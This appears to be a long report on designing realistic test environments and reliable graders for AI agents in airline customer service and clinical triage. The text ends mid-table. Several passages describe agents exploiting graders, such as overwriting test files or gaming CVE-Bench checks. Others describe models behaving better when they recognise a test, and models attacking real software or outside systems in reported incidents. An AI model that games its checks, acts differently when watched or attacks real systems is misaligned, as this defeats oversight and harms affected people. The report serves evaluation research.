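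The tools use FHIR, the standard that commercial record systems use to exchange data, so an agent could in principle move from the test to a hospital without new tools. *MedAgentBench* (2025) had already used FHIR for 300 tasks on 100 patient profiles with over 700,000 records, but most of its tasks are single steps, such as looking up one laboratory value.

Running each trial in a fresh container makes the trials comparable. If the refund agent pays a passenger $200 in one trial and the payment is still in the database for the next, the right action in the next trial is to refuse, so the agent faces a different task.

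The agent should have the same permissions in the test as at work, including the ability to do harm. Suppose the test's refund tool rejects any payment that the policy forbids, but the airline's real tool doesn't. Then no forbidden payment can occur in the test, so the insurer learns nothing about how often the agent would make one.

Real tools also fail. *τ^τ-bench* (pronounced "hyper-tau-bench"; Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) has an AI system build a customer-service agent from a business's records, then tests that agent on simulated customers. The business's software contains planted faults, such as a booking that goes through even though the system reports a timeout. One agent told its customer that such a booking had failed, an error that a test with only working tools would not have revealed.

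Limits on time, steps and cost can matter as much as the tasks. In *AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2026), a model plays a doctor who must reach a diagnosis by questioning a simulated patient and ordering tests. GPT-4 diagnosed 52% of cases correctly with 20 interactions, 25% with 10, and slightly fewer with 30 than with 20. If the triage assistant's real users give up after six messages, a test that allows 20 will overstate how well the assistant performs.

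Cost limits keep the tested agents close to products that someone would pay to run. In τ^τ-bench, each agent has a budget for its average conversation, and overspending lowers its score. Ten of the agents lost their whole score this way. *How to benchmark medical AI agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Ferber and colleagues, 2026) similarly calls for medical benchmarks to assess the use of resources. An environment where scans are free and instant can't do that.

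To repeat a test later, the tester must keep the same version of everything in it. Shi and colleagues run each build from a fixed software image, with two processors, 4 GB of memory and no internet, and stop any command after 120 seconds. The model that simulates the customer is usually the hardest part to keep unchanged, because its provider can withdraw it. A tester who expects to repeat a certification test for years might therefore prefer a model with downloadable weights, if it simulates customers well enough.

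### What realism costs

Many choices about the environment exchange control for realism.

| More realistic choice | What it adds | What the tester gives up |
|---|---|---|
| A live website instead of a frozen copy | Current prices, sold-out seats, redesigned pages | Repeatable runs and harmless mistakes |
| Real patient records instead of invented ones | Untidy data and unusual combinations of illnesses | Free sharing and certainty about the right answer |
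| A running clock instead of a record that waits | Delays, interruptions, patients who get worse | Identical runs and simple grading |
| A model-played user instead of a script | Replies to unexpected questions | The same messages in every run |
| Incomplete or conflicting rules instead of a consistent policy | Practice at noticing what nobody wrote down | A single correct outcome |

A certifier can use both a frozen copy and the live system in the same test. The refund agent could handle a thousand cases on a frozen copy of the booking system, then a few dozen on the live one with an employee approving each payment. If the results differ, the frozen copy may be missing something that affects the agent's performance.

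Benchmark designers often compromise by altering real patient records. Liu and colleagues took de-identified Stanford records, shifted dates, changed demographic details, adjusted clinical values, and had physicians check that the cases still made sense. *Synthetic Hospital* (2026) instead uses 1,268 invented patients. Anyone may copy their records, and the designers know the correct answers. Invented records are easier to inspect, but they contain only the complications that their designers thought of.

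Benchmarks built from real records often take the description of a case from the discharge summary, which a doctor wrote after learning the diagnosis. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (Zhu, Li and Mao, 2026) measured how much this could help models by giving four of them different descriptions of the same 1,053 emergency admissions. The models picked the right diagnosis from 50 categories in 25.4% of cases when they read what staff had recorded at arrival and the patient's earlier history, 39.7% when they read a summary in the style of existing benchmarks, and 45.3% when they read the history in the discharge summary.

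Deleting the names of diagnoses didn't narrow the gap, because other words, such as "melena" for the black stools that internal bleeding causes, still point to the answer. Some of the gap is legitimate, since the arrival records leave out what the patient told the emergency doctor, so Zhu and colleagues treat the gap as an upper limit on the effect of hindsight. Six interactive agents also scored an average of 7.2 percentage points higher with the benchmark summaries, but their ranking barely changed, so the difference matters much more for certifying agents than for ranking them.

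Builders must also decide what happens when an agent orders a test that the real patient never had. Many have a language model invent the result. Zhu and colleagues found that invented laboratory results contained too little diagnostic information, so an agent that orders the right test may get an uninformative result. By one measure, general-purpose models kept only 16–32% of the diagnostic information in real results, compared with 72% for a model trained on hospital records. By a more sensitive measure, the general-purpose models kept 43–62%. The researchers found almost no sign that models given the diagnosis revealed it in the laboratory results they invented.

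In PhysicianBench, nothing in the record changes unless the agent changes it. *Asclepius* (2026) describes the Clinical Environment Simulator, which simulates an emergency department shift lasting several hours. New patients arrive at random, vital signs drift, and test results come back after a delay. According to *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), the simulator also models beds, staff workload and equipment. The simulator tests whether an agent notices one patient getting worse while it is dealing with another. But random arrivals make some shifts harder than others, so the tester needs more runs. A patient's response to a wrong treatment is also only as realistic as the simulator's rules.

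### What the makers of τ^τ-bench gave up

Shi and colleagues broke each customer-service policy into single facts, such as the amount of a fee, and scattered them over 2,868 items, including handbooks, spreadsheets, emails and call recordings. In some tasks, a simulated client holds the remaining facts and reveals them only when asked. Agents built by the best system passed 23.9% of the test conversations, compared with 82.2% for agents built by an expert who knew the answers.

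Although cluttered, this business is tidier than a real one. The simulated client is a single model with fixed requirements, whereas real projects have several stakeholders who disagree and change their minds during the work. Every rule exists somewhere in the records or with the client, and the designers checked the material for consistency. In a real company, some rules contradict each other and others were never written down. Noticing these contradictions and gaps is part of the job, but Shi and colleagues say they don't measure it. Testing also ends when the builder hands over the agent, so the benchmark doesn't cover maintenance.

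They gave these things up so that they could grade the result. If two managers disagree about refunds for missed connections, no single final state of the database is correct. But an insurer should care about these cases, because an agent that never meets a policy gap in testing may invent a rule when it meets such a gap at work. The certifier could add some requests that the policy doesn't cover and pass the agent only if it hands them to a person. Those requests would then have a correct answer, but they would cover only the gaps that the certifier can think of.

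### Comparing simulated users with real people

A scripted user sends the same messages every time, which works for testing one narrow behavior, such as whether a refund agent asks for consent. But it can't answer a question the script's writer didn't expect, so most conversational benchmarks have a model play the user, as τ-bench does.

Two studies from 2026 replaced the simulated users of τ-bench with people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people to play the customer in all 165 airline and retail tasks, with three conversations per task. They then ran the same tasks with 31 different models as the customer, keeping the same agent (GPT-5.2) and grading. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers, and it scored higher with most general-purpose models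 than with people. An insurer that required a 75% success rate could have approved the agent after a test with simulated customers and rejected it after the test with people.

The simulated customers were too easy to deal with. People wrote very short messages in 29.0% of their turns, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o. People were polite in 15.3% of their turns, compared with 49.0% for GPT-4o. Simulated customers tended to supply their details all at once and seldom complained when the agent got something wrong. More capable models were not reliably more lifelike. Four models trained specifically to imitate users or characters gave the agent lower scores than people did, but Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following the task instructions.

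*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) examined differences between users. The researchers recruited nine groups, most of about 40 people, defined by country and, within the United States, by dialect and age. Each person worked through four of 18 retail tasks with GPT-4o as the agent. The researchers had picked three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, from tasks the agent had failed in all five runs with a simulated user to tasks it had always completed. Its average success rate with simulated users was therefore 50%. With American participants it was 45.2%, which looks reassuringly close.

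The averages hide errors in opposite directions. On tasks where the agent had always failed with simulated users, it succeeded with 30.8% of the Americans. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time, it succeeded with only 39.0%. Part of the first difference probably comes from how the researchers sorted the tasks. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task will fail five times in a row about 33% of the time (0.8^5), so some of the "impossible" tasks were just hard. That doesn't explain the drop from 60% to 39%, although the exact size of both gaps is uncertain because there were only three tasks per level.

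The agent succeeded with 50.6% of speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the gap was almost 19 percentage points. Differences between countries were not statistically significant. An airline that tests its agent with a single simulated user can't see such a gap in the results.

The agent's score across all 115 retail tasks rose from 67.0% to 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the simulated customer. A developer who is free to choose the simulated user can therefore gain almost nine points without improving the agent.

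Neither study used real customers. The participants followed instructions about someone else's order, and misreading those instructions can cause failures that a passenger with a real ticket wouldn't have. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users, and blamed the user in 62.2% of the first group and 40.0% of the second. Real passengers know what they want but have other difficulties, such as a lost booking number or a boarding call in five minutes. The scores with people are better evidence than the simulated ones, but they aren't estimates of how often an agent would succeed with real customers.

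Telling the simulated user to behave more like a person has had mixed results. Seshadri and colleagues reduced the mismatch for some groups by limiting the simulated user's politeness. Zhou, Sun and colleagues wrote a prompt based on their own findings and tried it on 50 tasks. Some of the simulated user's habits became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on their 100-point index. They recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons and having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain.

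### Simulated patients

A simulated patient has to stay faithful to a case while revealing it gradually. *Doctorina MedBench* (2026) uses typical rules, under which the model playing the patient receives a fixed case record, answers only the question asked and invents no facts. If the record has no answer, the model says it doesn't know or gives a negative answer. A negative answer is risky because it adds a clinical fact to the case. If the triage assistant asks a patient with a headache about a stiff neck and the record doesn't mention one, "no" makes a dangerous cause look less likely.

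Developers check whether the simulated patient follows its instructions. *TeleMedBench* (2026) measures whether replies agree with the case record and whether the patient raises every planned question. In *KlinikeBench* (2026), clinicians run each case, look for inconsistent replies and inappropriate disclosure, and revise the case before release. These checks are necessary, but a simulated patient can pass all of them and still use textbook language that real patients wouldn't. *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (2026) identifies oversharing and too little variety as the most common problems. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) compares simulated patients with the human actors who train medical students, because privacy rules make real consultations hard to obtain. A match would therefore show that the model resembles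 an actor, but not that it resembles a real patient.

AI models score lower when simulated patients are less helpful. *The Dialogue That Heals* (2025) made simulated patients more realistic in steps, first by having them hold back information, then by making their language more varied and less clear. At each step, GPT-4o mini gathered less information and made fewer correct diagnoses, though its replies became more empathetic. In *VeriSim* (2026), noisy communication reduced the accuracy of the medical model Meditron-70B from 78.4% to 62.8%, and that of the much smaller BioMistral-7B from 64.2% to 41.8%. Human evaluators rated the realism of these patients 4.05 out of 5, but a convincing patient can still be vaguer or clearer than most people who use a triage service. Testers need transcripts from that service to set the amount of noise.

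Some models also sometimes refuse to play difficult people. When Schmidgall and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to act out gender bias, it refused in 25 of 215 conversations. A simulated patient who is meant to be frightened, rude or mistrustful may therefore become reasonable partway through the test.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison between simulated and real users. It reports a randomized trial of chatbots as medical assistants and a repeat of the experiment with simulated participants. The simulated participants did better than the real ones and varied less, and their results only weakly predicted those of real people. The maker of the triage assistant could use simulated patients to find faults, but the regulator would still need a trial with people before accepting a figure for under-triage.

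### The software around the model

The harness also affects the score. Besides handling inputs and actions, it manages the model's memory and error recovery, as Xu and colleagues note. In one τ^τ-bench experiment, a single line of advice on structuring a telecom agent (sort requests by intent and review tool calls) raised the score from 31% to 67%. Switching Kimi K3, the model that built the agents, to another harness changed its score only from 16.1% to 17.9%, which could be chance because it built each agent only once per harness.

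The same tool can help one model and harm another. Schmidgall and colleagues gave models a notebook that carried over from case to case, which improved Llama 3's accuracy by up to 92% in relative terms, while GPT-3.5 did worse with every tool they tried. *Medmarks* reports that the second version of MedAgentBench added calculation tools, a new prompt and a memory that gains an instruction after each failure. If those failures come from the test's own tasks, the final score measures an agent that has practiced on the test.

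Liu and colleagues run every model in the same simple harness, which makes the comparison fair. A certifier instead needs to test the refund agent in the airline's own software, with nothing replaced. The certificate should name the model version, prompt, tools, permissions, memory, limits and any automatic checks on payments. A score for the model alone is weak evidence about the product, because the airline could double or halve the error rate without changing the model.

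### Models that recognize a test

Even a realistic environment can give misleading results if the model behaves differently when it treats the situation as a test. In a hypothetical example, the refund agent makes forbidden payments in 1% of conversations that it treats as tests and 5% of those that it treats as real, and it recognizes 80% of test conversations. The measured rate will be 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.8%, but the rate with real passengers will be 5%. Adding test cases would make the 1.8% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 5%.

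Evidence suggests this is a practical concern. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, replayed a cybersecurity test in which an Anthropic model had attacked a real software project. Newer Anthropic models attacked less often, but their outputs also identified the situation as a test more often. Their better conduct might carry over to real use, or it might depend partly on their recognizing a test. Their outputs are also an imperfect measure of this recognition, since a model could recognize a test without mentioning it.

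Models can also mistake a real environment for a simulated one. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes models that broke into real outside systems during tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. A developer therefore can't dismiss harmful conduct in a test because the model thought nothing was at stake, since it may think the same in deployment.

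Telling the model that the situation is real is not enough. When the UK institute told the attacking model that its target was a real, unrelated person, the attack rate didn't fall. Either the model didn't believe the statement or its belief made no difference, and the attack rate alone can't show which. Testers can remove obvious clues that the situation is a test, such as placeholder names and customers who recite every detail in their first message, and compare the model's behavior with and without them. If the behavior changes, the score can't represent how the model behaves in real use. Even if it doesn't change, the model may have relied on other clues, so the strongest check is to compare the test with closely supervised real work.

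### Checklist for inspecting an environment

- Run one case twice and confirm that both runs start from the same state.
- Compare the tools, permissions and limits with those of the product, and check that the agent can make the mistakes the certificate is about.
- Find out which tool faults, delays and gaps in the rules the environment leaves out.
- For each medical case, ask whether the author of the text already knew the diagnosis.
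- Read a sample of simulated conversations next to real ones.
- Change the model that plays the user and see how far the score moves.
- Ask for results with real people on part of the test, separately for each important group of users.
- Check that the tested system matches the product in its model, prompt, tools and memory.
- Try to reach the internet and the scoring files from inside the environment.
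- Search the transcripts for remarks about being in a test, and compare conduct with and without them.

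## Grading what the system did

After each trial, a grader scores what the system did. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) name two conditions that an agent's score depends on. *Task validity* means that an agent can solve a task if, and only if, it has the ability being tested. *Outcome validity* means that the grader records a pass if, and only if, the agent did the task correctly. A refund task lacks task validity if the passenger's booking is missing from the test database, because even a perfect agent will fail it. The task lacks outcome validity if the grader accepts a refund to the wrong card.

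### An audit of ten agent benchmarks

Zhu and colleagues turned these conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which also covers how openly a benchmark's makers report its weaknesses. They applied it to ten popular benchmarks and ran experiments to measure the effect of the flaws they found. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in reporting.

| Benchmark | Flaw | Effect |
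|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | In 38% of tasks, the correct outcome is no change | An agent that does nothing passes 38% |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Test inputs vary in their values but not in shape or memory layout | Overstates correctness by 31 points |
| WebArena | The grader ignores irrelevant extra text, and a model judge accepts some empty answers | Overstates performance by 1.4–5.2% |
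| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | Agents can overwrite the test files | An agent can score 100% without solving anything |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | Changes to live websites broke 13 of 46 tasks | Understates one agent's performance by 28 points |

In 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, the agent should refuse a request, such as one to change a non-refundable ticket. An agent that does nothing passes all of these tasks, so it beat the GPT-4o agent, which passed 35%. In another 2% of the airline tasks, the grader only checks whether the agent's messages contain a certain piece of text from the database, so an agent that also prints the whole database scores 40%.

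KernelBench's grader runs the agent's code and a correct program on the same random inputs and compares the results. The method is sensible, but every input for a task had the same shape, so code that works only for that shape passed.

People had vetted the tests in SWE-bench Verified by hand, but the tests still missed cases. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents passed 5.2% of the tasks without a correct fix, and 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions were wrong. Grading errors can therefore change rankings as well as absolute scores when they affect some systems more than others and the systems' scores are close.

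The checklist's scores are less useful to a certifier than these measured effects. The project's website gives τ-bench 50% for outcome validity and KernelBench 0%, although the error found in τ-bench was larger. Each checklist item counts equally, so the percentage reflects how many precautions the benchmark's makers took rather than how far off the results are. Task validity and outcome validity are also hard to separate. *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* presents the empty agent's success on τ-bench as a failure of task validity, while the website gives τ-bench full marks for task validity and deducts the points under outcome validity.

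Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack web applications. In one type of attack, the agent tells the database to pause if a guess about its contents is right, and learns the answer from the delay. The grader searched the database log for the pause command, so an agent could pass by putting the command anywhere in a query, even where it never ran. This flaw overstated performance by 32.5%. Another attack tricks the application into contacting a forbidden server. The grader checked only whether anyone had contacted that server, so agents could pass by contacting it themselves over the test network. The team noticed because agents passed this attack in every round of mock runs. Blocking the direct route reduced success rates by 10%. Together, the repairs reduced overestimation by 33 points.

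### Correct work that graders reject

Most of the flaws in that audit make scores too high. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, looked for errors that make scores too low. They reviewed the agents' reasoning, actions and screenshots from 150 attempts that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. Two AI models labelled every attempt. Two groups of people then separately labelled 104 of them, including all those on which the models disagreed.

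They judged 15.3% of the recorded failures to be wrong (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 10.7% of the recorded failures, the agent had done the task but the grader rejected the result, and in 4.7% the task itself was broken. For example, WebArena's grader failed an agent that had correctly listed the five posts it was asked to find, and one OSWorld task asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. The problem varied a lot by benchmark, with graders wrongly rejecting 5 of 23 attempts in WebArena and none of 24 in WorkArena, which checks specific fields in business records.

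Wrongly failed attempts change a score more when there are more failures. Suppose a grader fails 600 of 1,000 attempts and 10.7% of those failures, or 64, were correct. If all 400 passes are correct, the agent's true success rate is 46.4% instead of 40%. If the grader fails only 100 attempts, correcting the same percentage of failures raises the score from 90% to about 91%. Dong and colleagues did not examine any attempts recorded as passes, so their study can't show whether the scores were too low overall.

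### Reading logs as well as outcomes

Neither audit could have been done with pass rates alone. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators should routinely study the full record of what an agent received, did and produced. They describe a chain of inferences much like Kane's, from score to capability to usefulness to safe deployment, and a pass or fail result alone can't confirm any of these steps.

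Log analysis exposed a scoring bug that understated one Claude model's performance by 16% on HCAST, a set of tasks from the evaluator METR. It has also traced more than half of the failures on some benchmarks to tool errors. Customer service agents have refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount, and a pass rate doesn't distinguish those errors from harmless ones. Outputs can also pass and still not be good enough, such as code that passes its tests but that a project's maintainers wouldn't accept.

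In their case study, Kirgis and colleagues re-examined the airline tasks in τ-bench, using a strict measure that counts a task only if the agent completes it in all five attempts. They found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had led to an underestimate of nearly 50% for leading agents. The same benchmark had also given far too much credit to an agent that did nothing, and these errors don't cancel out because they affect different agents.

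Kirgis and colleagues agree that writing better graders helps, but point out that agents keep finding exploits nobody foresaw, which is a reason to read the logs as well. Reading logs can also go wrong. A long run can contain thousands of actions, so in practice models do much of the reading, and someone has to check their work. How accurate the models must be depends on the question. To show that the refund agent sometimes makes forbidden payments, an evaluator needs only a few confirmed cases, so the search should flag anything suspicious and let people discard the false alarms. To estimate how often the agent makes them, the evaluator also needs to know how many cases the search missed.

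### Testing the grader before testing the agent

A tester can find many of these faults before any real agent takes the test, by giving the grader work of known quality. The checklist recommends, for instance, an automatic solver that shows each task is possible, and tasks that an agent can't pass by guessing. For the refund agent, a set of such checks might look like this.

| Test agent | What it does | Correct score | What a different score suggests |
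|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Ends every conversation without acting | 0% | The grader rewards inaction |
| Random | Picks a booking and an action by chance | About 0% | Some tasks are easy to guess |
| Known good | Replays correct solutions written by experts | 100% | Some tasks are broken, or the grader rejects valid solutions |
| Known bad | Replays the same solutions with one planted error each | 0% | The grader can't detect that kind of error |

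Suppose the benchmark has 200 tasks, and in 60 of them the airline owes nothing. If the grader only compares databases, an agent that does nothing scores 30%. The tester can fix this by also requiring the agent to look up the booking and tell the passenger which rule applies. The tester then reruns the do-nothing agent, because the new check could also have faults.

The expected score for a random agent isn't always zero. If the triage assistant chooses among four levels of urgency, random answers will be right about 25% of the time on a balanced test. An assistant that recommends emergency care to everyone will catch every emergency, so the tester should run that policy too and check that it exceeds the limit on over-triage.

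The known good solutions should include several routes to the same result. If the policy allows either a refund or a voucher, the grader has to accept both. Useful planted errors include a payment to the wrong card, a second payment on top of the right one, and a correct refund without the passenger's consent. As noted earlier, τ-bench would pass the last one.

Testing the grader on solutions known to be correct and on solutions with planted errors measures how often it is wrong. If it passes 190 of 200 good solutions and 8 of 100 bad ones, it accepts 95% of correct work and 8% of incorrect work. But the planted errors include only those the tester thought of, so experts should also grade a random sample of real transcripts without seeing the grader's grades.

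### How HealthBench scores an answer

HealthBench grades each reply against a rubric written for that conversation, because a conversation about symptoms leaves no database to inspect. The rubrics contain over 48,000 criteria in all, with positive points for things a good reply contains and negative points for harmful or unhelpful ones. A model judge reads the conversation and the reply, then judges each criterion separately. The score is the points earned divided by the total of the positive points. A single reply can score below zero, but the average over all conversations can't.

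Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's version of the test, includes an illustrative case. A woman with type 2 diabetes is about to start insulin and fears needles and low blood sugar. Reply A below is the documentation's example, and the other two are invented variations.

| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains why she needs insulin | +5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
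| Gives instructions for safety monitoring | +7 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Addresses her fear of needles | +6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Tells her to consult a professional about doses | +4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Makes up clinical information | −8 | 0 | −8 | 0 |
| Is too technical | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Score** | **out of 22** | **100%** | **64%** | **68%** |

Reply B contains an invented medical fact, and Reply C leaves out how to watch for low blood sugar. They get nearly the same score because a reply's strengths offset its faults. Scoring this way is reasonable for improving a model, but a regulator who sees an average of 66% can't tell whether the replies are mostly incomplete or sometimes dangerous.

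A HealthBench score also depends on the judge. Inspect Evals reran OpenAI's o3 model on 250 conversations with a small, cheap judge and got 50.5%, compared with 60% in the original results. On the harder version, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 20.5% in the rerun and 2% originally. The reruns used only some of the conversations, so the judge may not explain the whole difference. A pass mark for HealthBench would mean little unless it specified the judge.

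### HealthBench Professional

HealthBench Professional applies the same scoring to questions from clinicians. It has 525 cases, selected from 15,079 conversations, and some are deliberate attempts to make the model fail. The official score also adjusts for answer length (*InclusionMed*, 2026). This makes sense because about 39% of the criteria in the original HealthBench concern completeness, which rewards answers that include as much as possible.

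OpenAI launched the benchmark together with a product, ChatGPT for Clinicians, according to Becker's Physician Leadership in *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*. The product scored 59.0%, and answers written by physicians scored 43.7%. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how feedback from its network of physicians informs ChatGPT's replies and becomes criteria for evaluating them. A high score may therefore partly reflect how well the model has learned one group's idea of a good answer. OpenAI also had a separate panel of physicians compare replies directly. The panel rated replies from a newer model, GPT-5.5 Instant, above those from physicians who had unlimited time and internet access. That comparison doesn't depend on a model judge, but OpenAI ran it and sells the model.

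*MDIA* (Cruz and Rey-Blanco, 2026) shows how much a system's score can depend on the test software. Cruz and Rey-Blanco work for TietAI, whose clinical system scored 62.7% with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as the judge and 65.9% with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In 115 of the 525 cases, the clinician asks a follow-up question, but the standard test software passes on only the last message. The system might receive "give me a table" without the earlier messages that explain what the table is about. When Cruz and Rey-Blanco passed on the whole conversation, an earlier version of their system gained 5.0 points with one judge and 6.3 with another. Both gains are larger than the 3.7 points by which their final system beat OpenAI's product.

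### NOHARM and the severity of errors

*NOHARM* is a benchmark that records how much harm each error could cause. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues built it from 100 real consultations between doctors and specialists, plus ten variants of each (*First, do NOHARM*, 2025). Eight language models proposed 17,278 actions a doctor might take in these cases, and physicians reduced them to 4,249 distinct ones. Three physicians then rated each action from 1 to 9.

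The system should recommend any action rated 7 or higher, and leaving one out is an error of omission. Recommending an action rated 3 or lower is an error of commission. Actions rated 4 to 6 carry no penalty. Errors on actions rated 1 or 9 could cause severe harm, those on actions rated 2 or 8 moderate harm, and those on actions rated 3 or 7 mild harm.

The main score combines *precision*, the share of the system's recommendations that are appropriate, and *recall*, the share of appropriate actions that it recommended, both weighted by severity. As an example with invented weights, suppose mild, moderate and severe errors have weights of 1, 2 and 3. A patient with a sudden headache needs an emergency scan (severe if omitted) and advice not to drive (mild). The system advises the patient not to drive, but omits the scan and recommends an unsuitable drug (moderate). Its precision is 1/(1+2),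 or 33%, and its recall is 1/(3+1), or 25%. The F1 score, which is twice their product divided by their sum, is 29%.

The rate of severe errors is more useful to a certifier. Across the AI systems in the main analysis, severe errors occurred in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and more than 80% of these errors were omissions. Wu and colleagues also scored a doctor who does nothing, the clinical counterpart of an empty agent. Doing nothing had potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, so every system was better than no advice.

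An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe, which lowers the count of severe errors. But the grader often treats an action as missing when the reply implies it without stating it, which inflates the count of omissions. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that such omissions matter most if a clinician follows the advice as though it were complete.

NOHARM needs a model judge only to identify which actions a reply contains, because physicians have already decided which ones are harmful. On 1,410 labels, the judge's chance-corrected agreement with physicians was 0.80, about the same as the 0.78 between physicians (1 is perfect agreement).

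### Whether model judges agree with physicians

Judging the quality of clinical reasoning is harder than recognizing an action. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) collected 9,217 scores for *GRAND-ROUNDS*. Eleven physicians had given these scores to answers from 160 clinicians and nine AI models in seven earlier studies. The researchers then had three leading models grade answers with the published rubrics.

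| Type of case | Agreement between physicians | Best model judge's agreement with physicians |
|---|---|---|
| NEJM Healer cases | 77% | 82% (Claude) |
| Emergency department cases | 88% | 91% (Claude) |
| Landmark diagnostic cases | 67% | 68% (Gemini) |
| Difficult published diagnoses | 92% | 87% (GPT-5) |
| Management decisions | 95% | 84% (Claude) |

The table overstates the judges' performance because it shows the best model for each task, chosen after the results were known. No single model matched the physicians on all five tasks. On the landmark cases, Gemini reached 68%, GPT-5 30% and Claude 28%. Those cases are scored on a 19-point scale, which leaves a lot of room for small differences, but the average scores differed too. Gemini gave 74% of the available points, like the physicians, while Claude gave 57%.

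No judge was consistently strict, either. Claude's scores were 17 points below the physicians' on the difficult diagnoses and 4 points above them on the emergency cases, so adding a constant wouldn't correct them. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a study by Nasser in which model judges showed almost no agreement on absolute scores (0.042, where 0 is chance level). Each judge was consistent with itself, so running one repeatedly will not reveal its bias.

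Buckley and colleagues trained a smaller open model, PrecepTron, as a judge using only 2 to 46 physician-scored cases per task. On three of the five tasks, its agreement with physicians matched or exceeded their agreement with each other. However, a judge trained this way also learns the physicians' scoring habits, including excessive leniency.

How leniently answers are graded can matter more than the choice of judge. Buckley and colleagues gave GPT-5 at most about the first 40 words of difficult published cases. PrecepTron counted 42% as solved if the right diagnosis could appear anywhere in a list of ten, but 12% if it had to come first. The looser rule can give credit for a list of ten possible causes of a headache, which doesn't tell the user whether to go to hospital.

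Disagreement among physicians limits how well anyone can check an AI judge against them. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analyzed 60,896 decisions by 186 physicians on whether replies met HealthBench's criteria. The physicians were split on 22.5% of the replies, and on 25.8% where the criterion concerned emergency referrals. GPT-4.1, as the judge, agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with each other.

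Differences between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in their decisions, so replacing the harshest graders would hardly reduce disagreement. Differences between criteria explained 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case. Missing context or ambiguous wording in a conversation more than doubled the odds that physicians disagreed, though it explained only about 3% of the variation. Real medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Test writers can therefore reduce some disagreement by supplying the missing facts. But noticing what is missing is part of the triage assistant's job, so the writers would need to put those facts in the grader's notes and not in the user's message.

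A judge that agrees with physicians as often as they agree with each other can stand in for one more physician, but its verdicts can still be wrong. If most physicians underestimate a rare warning sign, a judge that closely matches them will too. For triage, a better check is to include cases where the patient's later diagnosis is known.

### Grading process, safety and use of resources

The grading methods described so far mainly score a final answer or state. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues argue that this isn't enough for medical agents, because a correct diagnosis after needless or badly ordered tests is worse than the same diagnosis after an efficient workup. They propose grading whether each action was sensible at the time and whether the agent avoided unsafe steps (such as prescribing without checking for contraindications) and unnecessary tests, referrals and costs. Their article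 includes no test of whether such scores predict better care.

A process grader may reject good work because it took an unexpected route, just as WebArena's grader rejected good but unexpected answers. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues suggest that expert panels define an acceptable range of practice rather than one ideal sequence. For the refund agent, a panel could set a few rules for every conversation, such as getting consent before any change, and otherwise leave the order of steps open.

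They acknowledge that such benchmarks will be expensive, since they require realistic simulated clinics and experts to keep the standards up to date. More checks also give the grader more chances to be wrong. PhysicianBench has 670 checkpoints across 100 cases, an average of 6.7 per case, and an agent must pass every checkpoint in a case to pass the case. If the grader wrongly rejected 2% of correct steps, and its errors were independent, a perfect agent would pass only about 87% of cases (0.98^6.7).

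### Correcting a score for grader error

If a tester knows how often the grader is wrong, they can correct the score. Let *p* be the true share of tasks that the system does correctly. Let *s*, the grader's sensitivity, be the share of correct work that it passes, and let *f* be the share of incorrect work that it passes. The observed pass rate *q* is then

*q* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*

and solving for the true rate gives

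*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

The refund grader from the earlier checks has *s* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.08. If the agent handles 98% of cases correctly, the observed pass rate is 0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.08, or 93.3%. The apparent error rate is therefore 6.7%, more than three times the true rate of 2%. Out of 1,000 cases, the grader records 67 failures, and 49 of them are correct work. As the agent improves, the grader's mistakes make up a larger share of the recorded failures.

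The correction becomes unstable when *s* and *f* are close together, because it divides any uncertainty in the observed rate by the difference between them.

| Sensitivity (*s*) | False-pass rate (*f*) | *s* − *f* | Effect of a 3-point error in the observed rate |
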